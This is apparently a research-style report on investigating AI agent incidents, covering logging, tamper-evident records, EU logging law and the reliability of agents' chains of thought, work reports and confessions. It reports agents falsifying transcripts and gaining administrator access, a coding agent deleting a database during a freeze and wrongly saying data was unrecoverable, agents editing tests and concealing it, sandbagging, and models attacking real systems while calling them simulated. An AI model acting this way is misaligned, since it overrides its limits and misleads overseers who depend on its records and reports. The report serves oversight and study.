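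It was sometimes unclear who had written a message. Before the attack, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single Artifactory credential, so the credential did not identify which agent had made a request. On the board, agents used names they had chosen themselves. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight*, a summary of METR's findings, one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July. Nineteen agents then published keys for digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day, but METR found that one agent had acted on a signature it never checked. Separate credentials for each instance would have let investigators identify senders more reliably.

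Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why. The transcripts record the stop, but the reason would be in the logs of the system that ran the agents. The stop did much to end the attack, so investigators would want those logs to find out whether a safeguard, a person or a coincidence was responsible.

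An investigator also needs records of human decisions. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, when heavy use by agents had knocked out the server, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know how significant the message board was. To explain why, an investigator would need the messages staff sent at the time, which would show what the on-call team knew and what it passed on.

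None of these gaps casts much doubt on the main findings about how many agents took part or what they were trying to do, because those findings are based on many transcripts and tens of thousands of messages. The gaps matter more for narrower questions, such as which agent acted first during a busy hour.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report, which states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different attempts or different copies of the logs. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR read, so investigators should ask how each copy was made before they rely on it.

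The copy of the message board has a similar problem, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. METR saw no successful attempt to delete or edit a message and thought that agents had little reason to try, but it could not rule out changes. Daily copies stored where the agents could not reach them would have shown whether any messages had been changed.

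The program that records an agent should run outside the agent's environment and send each entry to storage where entries can be added but not changed. The storage also needs its own administrator credentials, because otherwise an agent that steals the administrator credentials for the systems it works on could rewrite its own records.

A chain of checksums can reveal tampering with the records. The recorder computes a short code from each entry and the code for the entry before it, so changing one entry alters its code and every code that follows. If the company regularly sends the latest code to an outsider, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries undetected. The chain protects an entry only after the recorder has stored it, so it can't reveal that an entry was false from the beginning. To detect a false entry, investigators have to compare the transcript with a separate record, such as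 the log of the service that received the command.

People can destroy evidence too, often for good reasons. After a break-in, security staff want to wipe and rebuild the affected machines as quickly as possible, which erases anything that hasn't been copied. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of Artifactory, it took the server offline and preserved its storage, then brought a rebuilt server online the next day. It is right to preserve the storage before rebuilding, though copying may have to wait if an attack is still spreading.

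Preserving a model doesn't guarantee that investigators can use it. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it, so METR could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The restriction was understandable, since the model had just broken into another company. But it prevents reruns like those that revealed so much about Mythos 5, at least until someone provides an isolated place to run the model.

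### Logging duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but this requirement does not apply yet. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

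The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed the main duties. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the three logging articles. The new dates, as listed in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, depend on the type of system:

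- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which Annex I lists

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write the high-risk requirements, including Article 19 on keeping logs, into the separate rules for machinery. These changes should also apply by 2 August 2028.

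Even then, the law will leave much of the list above to the developer's discretion. Article 12 describes the purposes that logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and does not mention system prompts, chains of thought or messages between agents. Technical standards could fill in the details, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of those the Commission requested for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

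Many agents will also fall outside these rules, because the duty depends on what a system is for, not how freely it acts. The agent that deleted the backup would probably not count as high-risk if it managed an ordinary company's servers. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That exemption might well cover the research model in the Hugging Face incident.

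The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which developers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Unless developers must also keep detailed logs, those that store fewer records could have less to report.

### Privacy and trade secrets

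An agent's log may contain private emails, passwords, medical questions or a colleague's unfinished work. As soon as the log exists, an intruder could steal it or an employer could search it for reasons unrelated to any accident. Deleting logs quickly reduces these risks, but it can also destroy evidence of an accident that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic did not find Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in until August. Deleting the transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence, and even keeping them for the EU's six-month minimum might not have been long enough.

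Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs further investigation. They would keep logs longer from the start where an accident is more likely or could do more harm, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. Incident reports would contain only redacted extracts, but investigators could request the rest.

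A full investigation may be impossible when a customer's contract prevents the developer from storing anything. Strict eligibility rules for these contracts could at least reduce misuse. These customers could also keep the logs on their own systems, so that investigators could ask them for the logs while the developer still stored nothing.

Aviation handles a similar conflict by allowing the recording but restricting its use. American law bars the NTSB from publicly releasing cockpit audio, although the agency can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. People who work with agents need comparable protection, since a log of every question they ask could also be used to monitor their performance. Investigators can also limit exposure during the analysis. Hugging Face analysed the attack with a model on its own computers, so none of the credentials in the log left the company.

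Storage costs are a weaker objection, at least for text. Many of the transcripts METR reviewed were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Ten million tokens take up roughly 40 megabytes, so even 1,300 transcripts of that length would fit on a laptop. Copies of models and entire machines take far more space, and companies may reasonably keep those only for riskier work or after an incident.

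Trade secrecy limits who may see a record, but it is not a good reason to avoid keeping one. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought, and removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Those conclusions mostly concern what the agents did, and training was outside the scope of METR's inquiry, so readers who want to know whether training made the attack more likely have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

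## What an agent reports about its own actions

Records show what an agent did, but often not why it did it or whether it had doubts. To find out, investigators may have up to three accounts from the agent itself: the chain of thought it wrote while acting, the report it made when the task ended or went wrong, and its answers to later questions.

The agent that deleted old files during a backup shows how a chain of thought, a report and a later answer differ. Its chain of thought might read "backup complete, safe to delete", which is a true explanation if the status page led it to delete the files. It might then report that it freed disk space after confirming that the backup was complete. A report is true if each of its claims matches the facts, and this one is false because the backup was still running. If the engineer asks a week later why the agent did not check the age of the page, it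 might answer that the disk was about to fill up. That answer is true only if the state of the disk affected the decision, and the instance answering may know about the decision only from the transcript.

Any of these accounts can leave out something the reader needed to know. It can contain an error, as the report about the backup does. It can give a reason that the agent made up afterwards, which psychologists call confabulation. It can also be deceitful, if the agent knew it was false or misleading. Deceit is the hardest to establish because investigators cannot observe an intention, but they can sometimes show that the agent noted a problem in its chain of thought and left it out of the report.

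### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by the company Replit, and posting about it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent could change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run the command without permission and had panicked when a query returned nothing. It also told him that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not recover the data, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

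The agent's admission was correct, and Replit could check it against the database's log. But the agent was wrong to say that the data couldn't be recovered, and a user who believed it might have rebuilt the data by hand or given up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the relevant internal documentation, which suggests that it was mistaken rather than lying. An agent that doesn't know whether a rollback will work should say so or test it.

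The agent said it panicked, but no record could confirm this. People who accidentally destroy a database often say they panicked, and models learn from text that people wrote, so the agent could have given that explanation whatever caused the deletion.

### How far people can explain themselves

People also give reasons that played no part in what they did. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard about such a situation tended to guess the same reasons that people in it had given. They concluded that both groups were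 drawing on common beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour.

A person usually knows what they were paying attention to and what they planned to do, even if they are wrong about what influenced them. Investigators can therefore learn more from asking a pilot "What were you looking at?" than from asking "Why did you miss it?"

Even careful witnesses misremember. After landing an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain of US Airways flight 1549 told the NTSB that he had kept the aircraft safely above its minimum speed once the flaps were out. The flight data recorder showed that it was 15 to 19 knots too slow over the last 200 feet of the descent. The NTSB treated the gap between the speed he intended and the speed he flew as evidence of stress and workload, not dishonesty.

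Dekker advises investigators to let people tell their story before showing them any recording, because a replay can change what they remember. An agent has no memory separate from its transcript, so showing it the transcript doesn't distort its memory in this way. For the same reason, agreement between the agent's account and the transcript proves less than it would for a pilot. Unlike with a pilot, investigators can put each question to a fresh copy of the agent, so that earlier questions don't influence later answers.

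### Whether the chain of thought mentions what mattered

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers cannot easily observe that process, so they usually introduce something meant to influence the answer and check whether it appears in the chain of thought.

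In the best-known test of this kind, Anthropic researchers in 2025 gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Richard Young repeated the test in *Lie to Me* (2026) on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Those models acknowledged the hint between about 40% and 90% of the time. The overall rate varied by up to 13 percentage points depending on which of three methods was used to classify the same responses.

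Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. An investigator with only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested whether models disclose using a hint when doing so takes effort. It gave 11 models science questions that each model could normally answer, along with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated the answer outright, so models could use them without any working, while complex hints required a calculation to decode. All the models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 did this most, choosing the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. With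 complex hints, the rate of undisclosed use fell close to the level expected by chance in most models, because they had to write out the calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but nearly always disclosed it.

If this holds outside the laboratory, an elaborate plan will probably leave traces in the chain of thought, while a quick decision to trust a status page may not. More capable models also need to write out less. Most of the models had to write out their working to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did, so a plan that one model has to write out may leave no trace in a more capable model's chain of thought.

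Agents get much of their information through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models recorded in their chain of thought a decision to tailor an answer to a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. Every model recorded it less often when the evidence of those preferences came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably remove it. The study tested preferences rather than facts such as those on a status page, but the result is a reason to check what an agent's tools returned even when its reasoning doesn't mention it.

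A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. For instance, a model may give the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions, justifying each with a different argument. A doubt in the chain of thought is therefore good evidence that the agent raised it, but the absence of doubt is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, especially if the developer penalised incriminating reasoning in training and so taught the model to hide it.

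### Reports at the end of a task

Few people read a long chain of thought, so an agent's colleagues often see only its final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the agents' records. It found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

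Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version was running and healthy, based on a check of the old version. Both agents had done real work but claimed more than their evidence supported. Other claims misstated what the agent had observed, credited its work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. These proportions may not hold for errors that users never notice.

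In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) looked for omissions that the agent knew about. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes regardless of capital letters and punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or altering the test, which the instructions forbade.

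Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238. Five other models cheated 467 times in total. According to two AI judges, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of those cases, but disclosed it even partly in its report in only 55%. In 34%, the agent recognised the conflict but either said nothing about it or misrepresented its code. Some agents truthfully reported that all the tests had passed, but didn't say how they had made them pass.

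In 98 of 120 cases, Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised a conflict and concealed it, while Kimi K3 cheated in 83 but disclosed the conflict at least partly every time. Concealing a recognised conflict is about as close as an outside observer can get to showing deceit, although Ozer and Nti designed this part of the analysis after reading the transcripts. In a further 280 runs, they told the models that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated, which fits the argument for not punishing disclosure.

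Agents doing simulated office work also omit things they know from their reports. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, sometimes one in an internal document. When the software pressed them to finish, they broke the documents' rules in 44% of runs, almost always after the rule had appeared in front of them. Their final reports often did not mention the violation.

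An admission of failure is usually more reliable than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial or complete failure conflicted with the records. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little to gain by inventing a failure nobody asked about.

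Investigators need both the agent's report and the log of its actions before they call it dishonest. *Truthgate* (2026) describes nine runs in which a small model declared an impossible task done after editing the test it could not otherwise pass. A check of its actions alone would have classed all nine as lies, but the model had disclosed every edit. In at least one report, it accurately described what it had changed but gave a doubtful reason, calling the edit a typo fix.

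Reporting habits can also change between versions of a model for no obvious reason. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, changing only the random order and sampling. Across these runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change the habit, because training rewarded correct answers and left honesty about failure to chance.

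In the same study, an arbitrary polite phrase also appeared after some training runs and not others. When the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit rule, 19 of 20 trained models followed the rule perfectly. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than today's agents, but they suggest that a developer who wants dependable reports should train for them explicitly and test each new version.

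### Answers to later questions

An agent's explanation of why it acted is useful to an investigator only if the agent can detect some of what is going on inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a genuine report of an internal state. The description must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different description. The model must not have inferred the state from reading its own output. And it must have registered the state internally before describing it.

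Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capitals, directly into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They may have invented some of the details they added, such as how intense the thought felt. These two models were the most capable tested and did best, so newer ones may do better.

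In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model said it had chosen the word. A model may therefore sincerely report choosing an action that it did not choose.

A denial is not conclusive either. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had inserted a concept, even though its internal activity showed signs of detecting it. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms. The same model may therefore give an accident investigator a false denial or a correct report, depending on what it has read beforehand.

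Some models also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that one version of Meta's Llama admitted to four traits, including inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of answers, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model with no hidden fault that gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details taken mostly from the question. A confession under questioning therefore deserves less trust than an admission an agent volunteers in a report.

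Pressure from the questioner can have a similar effect. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested how agents responded when users insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user in all six replies, while Claude Code never did. An investigator who opens with "You ignored the warning, didn't you?" may get agreement from one agent and a correction from another. Anthropic found that wording also affected its models' answers about real incidents.

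Asking an agent whether it would cheat is not much use either. Ozer and Nti gave models written dilemmas before the programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of its 120 programming tasks.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to give a better account of its actions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when asked, writes a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task can keep its reward for the answer and still be rewarded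 for admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence to make the word counts look right. In its confession, it reported that the counts were wrong.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that learns to cheat on its main task is unlikely to learn to cheat on its confession too. Suppose a false confession would fool the judge half the time. An honest confession still has a higher expected reward if the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, which is likely because a model that cheated can point to exactly how it cheated. OpenAI tested this by training with a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge on the main task, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of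 its failures.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that it failed to confess must be larger. If it had broken instructions in half the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in eleven.

Barak and colleagues' follow-up in January 2026 used an improved version of the training, which made the model more likely to admit that bad behaviour had violated an instruction. Previously, it had often claimed to be unsure. Results worsened on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but omitted the motive an investigator would want to know, which was to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well.

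A more basic limit for accident investigation is that an agent can confess only to mistakes it knows about. OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused or had not noticed its mistake. The agent that trusted the out-of-date status page believed that it had followed its instructions, so it would have had nothing to confess. The incentive for honesty is also weaker in such cases, because a judge has to check all of the work to verify "I did nothing wrong", whereas it can verify "I cheated here" quickly.

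Barak and colleagues recommend using confessions together with the chain of thought. A model may answer every question on the form honestly and still not mention a problem the form doesn't ask about, but its chain of thought might reveal it. In their preliminary comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though many of the tests measured the influence of hints, which confessions were not designed to report. However, confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

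*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest reviewer in a small set of additional weights, which developers switch on only after the main model has finished. Developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without changing how the agent works. The paper also summarises earlier research in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes went on to admit hidden objectives.

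### What a required self-report should contain

OpenAI's form covers instructions, compliance and doubts, but an accident report should also cover actions, harm and evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording which actions an agent attempted and completed with each tool, and what it was probably trying to achieve. Yang and colleagues cite a recommendation to link an agent's claims to the commands it ran, the files it changed and checks of the system's actual state. The form below combines these ideas, using the lost backup as an example.

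| The agent states | Example | Record to point to |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction as it understood it | Free disk space, but wait for the backup to finish | Engineer's messages |
| Actions taken or attempted, and their purpose | Deleted old files to free space | File server's log |
| Departures from instructions | None known | Engineer's messages and file server's log |
| The information that each irreversible action relied on | Status page showing "complete"; did not check when it was last updated | Copy of the page as the agent received it |
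| Doubts it had while acting | None | Chain of thought |
| Suspected harm, and whether anyone has tested recovery | Possible data loss if the page was out of date; recovery not tested | Backup server's log |

The row about irreversible actions matters most here. The agent had no doubts and knew of no departure from its instructions, so a form covering only those would not have revealed the cause. Asking what the deletion relied on brings out the status page even if the agent doesn't realise it made a mistake. The last row would have helped Lemkin, because it separates "recovery is impossible" from "I have not tried it".

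The form has rows for what the agent understood, relied on and doubted, much as an investigator would ask a pilot what they were looking at. Investigators can compare each of these answers with the transcript. The form has no row for why the agent erred, because agents answer that question least reliably.

The instance that acted should write the report as soon as it suspects harm, before its scaffold condenses the history or the task ends. It is better to collect the agent's account first and attach the log afterwards, as Dekker recommends with people and recordings, because differences between the two may be informative. If the scaffold instead filled in the list of actions from the log, it would prevent many of the errors that Yang and colleagues found, but the agent might fit its account to the log.

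People would soon stop reading full reports if agents wrote one after every task. Companies could require a full report only when an agent deletes something, spends money, reaches an unfamiliar system or suspects harm, and accept a short summary otherwise. Another model can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records, using their list of common faults. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60% when given only a general request to find them. About one in eleven of the detector's alarms was false, so a person should look at the records before accusing an agent.

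## Testing an agent's account of an accident

Investigators can use logs to confirm that an agent published a file, but not what it believed at the time. This is a problem when the agent's main excuse is what it believed. Claude models that broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026 wrote in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic accepted this excuse in July, tested it over the next six weeks, and then withdrew its acceptance.

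### The July claim and the September correction

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, found three incidents the next day and published its account on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt had ruled out internet access, so the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were simulated. Anthropic also took some encouragement from how the three models differed. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, while the newest, an internal research model, stopped once it realised its target was real.

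The July account already contained reasons for doubt. Mythos 5 had worried early on that PyPI was real, but dismissed the worry partly because it did not recognise the issuers of the websites' security certificates and partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. Both are poor reasons. People use a model some time after its training data ends, so the model should expect later dates and unfamiliar names on the real internet.

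When Anthropic withdrew the explanation on 9 September, it said it had relied on the models' own statements partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Some coverage has repeated the original explanation since the correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, said that the environment had misled the model and that "the model believed it".

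### Four methods

Anthropic used four methods to test the models' account, and each has a different weakness.

Investigators go through the transcript action by action, comparing the reasoning the model wrote before each action with the evidence it had just received and with what it did next. This reasoning is the only explanation that dates from the accident itself. But models do not write down everything that influences them, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

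Investigators can ask the model follow-up questions by cutting the transcript off at a chosen action, inserting a message from a human, and recording the model's answer. They can repeat this at hundreds of points to see how the answers change as the task goes on. The answers depend heavily on the wording. A general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" A question also makes the model consider something it may never have considered while working.

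Resampling from edited transcripts is the closest thing to an experiment on the accident. Investigators change one thing in the transcript shortly before the harmful action, then compare how often the model takes the action in edited and unedited reruns. If correcting a belief doesn't change how often the model takes the action, the action probably did not depend on that belief. When a rerun lasts more than one turn, another Claude model makes up the results of the tool calls, so nothing reaches the real internet. However, the edits and made-up results may be unconvincing, and the rerun model inherits everything the original agent had already done.

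*Interpretability.* While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which determine what it writes next. Anthropic used two tools to read them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in a paragraph of text. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. If a model writes a confident sentence while its activations resemble those that usually precede "perhaps", it may be representing a doubt it has not written down. An NLA's description can include invented details, and the template lens gives only a score for a single word, so Anthropic gives more weight to a result that both tools support.

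### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Separate copies of Mythos 5, which saw each tool result on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, the agent made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. According to Anthropic, it treated the results as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real in the remaining 27%.

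The comparison is not quite fair to the agent, because the agent had read a prompt saying it had no internet access and the copies had not. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude that a result is real than one with no expectations. Researchers also asked the copies whether each result looked real, while nobody had asked the agent. This explains little of the gap, because even among the actions where the agent took a position, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time.

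If the agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign of reality is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation, then each sign triples the odds that the internet is real. After one sign the probability is still only about 3%, so the agent can reasonably keep calling its surroundings simulated. After five independent signs the odds are 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. The signs in the incident were not fully independent, since one very elaborate replica could account for many of them. Even so, the agent saw far more than five, and it should have become less confident as the run went on.

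The model's answers moved the other way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed itself to publishing the package, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the package around action 1,400. It rose to about 40% after the software condensed the agent's history for the second time, which suggests that the agent's own accumulated reasoning had been keeping it down. But the first condensation had lowered the figure, so shortening the history does not reliably correct a model's judgement.

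Järviniemi and colleagues found the same one-sidedness in the AISI incident. The software project that Mythos 5 targeted contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often inferred from it that the project's maintainer was an AI. But a human who uses a coding assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the model's answers about the maintainer. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Careless reasoning alone would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

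### What Mythos 5 admitted when questioned

Besides the evidence, who was likely to read its answers affected how often Mythos 5 admitted that it might be doing real harm. Anthropic's promise of privacy raised the rate from 13% to 27%. Mythos 5 also admitted this in 13% of answers given straight after a dangerous action and 17% of those given after other actions, a difference too small to mean much.

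The rise may have occurred because the model held back its doubts when it expected people to read them. Or the model may have taken the offer of privacy as an invitation to confess, and some models confess to things they have not done. Investigators could test which explanation is right by asking the same pair of questions during an exercise that really is simulated. If admissions doubled there too, the offer of privacy would be producing them regardless of the facts.

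When the model conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic's researchers also asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the concession and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, the model had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

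Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed. That may be too strong, because a person who is challenged can sincerely change their mind. The direction of the change is more telling, because the model became surer that the target was simulated after a challenge that contained no new evidence for this, only a reason why it would be awkward if the target were real.

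### What changed Mythos 5's actions

Anthropic used the resampling experiments to test whether any of these stated beliefs affected what the model did. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, when it was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to settle on publishing the package. They edited the preceding text to include signs of either a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or a fake one, then let the model continue for five turns.

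| Restarted at action 67 | No added evidence | Signs of a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the target may be real | About 11% | About 88% |
| Model acts outside its sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |

At action 58, the model acted outside its sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, and signs that the system was fake again had no clear effect on its actions. In one rerun it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". The original transcript contains five similar remarks that the agent's next step would work whether or not the internet was real. None of the five came just before a harmful action, so they suggest indifference to whether the internet was real more than indifference to harm.

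This indifference had a limit. When researchers added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. If the model had already known it was on the real internet and had not cared, the line would have given it no new information. But the line may also have worked as a warning, because explicitly ruling out a replica suggests that the reader should stop.

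Mythos 5 was harder to stop in the reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues. They restarted the model just before it submitted its malicious code, using the kind of condensed summary the software normally makes of an agent's history. They then edited the summary to state or imply that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every rerun, even with 16 edits. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 reruns.

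The position of the information may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, whereas the AISI experiment edited a summary that also contained the agent's plan. Anthropic's reminder about which systems were in scope stopped 90% of reruns when the model had just read it, but only 55% after the model had taken one more turn. A model that has started on a course of action seems to need a new reason to abandon it.

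### The internal research model

The internal research model considered much more seriously whether the internet it had found was real. After its target shut down, it used roughly 50,000 tokens to reason about the question and ran experiments to test it. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply came back faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

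| How the evidence was classified | Original reasoning | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 31% | 66% |
| Simulated | 38% | Not given |
| Ambiguous | 24% | Not given |
| No position | 7% | Not given |

The research model's bias was milder than Mythos 5's, although Anthropic cautions that its figures for the research model come only from the period when the model was actively debating the question. In 75% of the researchers' replays of that debate, the model again wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated.

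This model also admitted bias more readily. It conceded at least some bias in every answer and conceded it fully in 60%. In 28%, it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. But the researchers had told the model in their question that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and some agents agree with whatever a questioner insists on. The answers in which the model reexamined the evidence and revised its conclusion are therefore better evidence than those in which it simply agreed.

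In the replays, this model's decision to stop looked more like luck than the hopeful sign Anthropic had taken it for in July. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and gave it up to ten actions to back away. It backed away in 5.5% of reruns, and in none when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. Researchers then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The model backed away every time if the opening stated that the situation was real, never if it stated that the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time if the opening was neutral. Believing the situation was real clearly made the model more likely to back away, but seeing a real company's name rarely led it to that belief.

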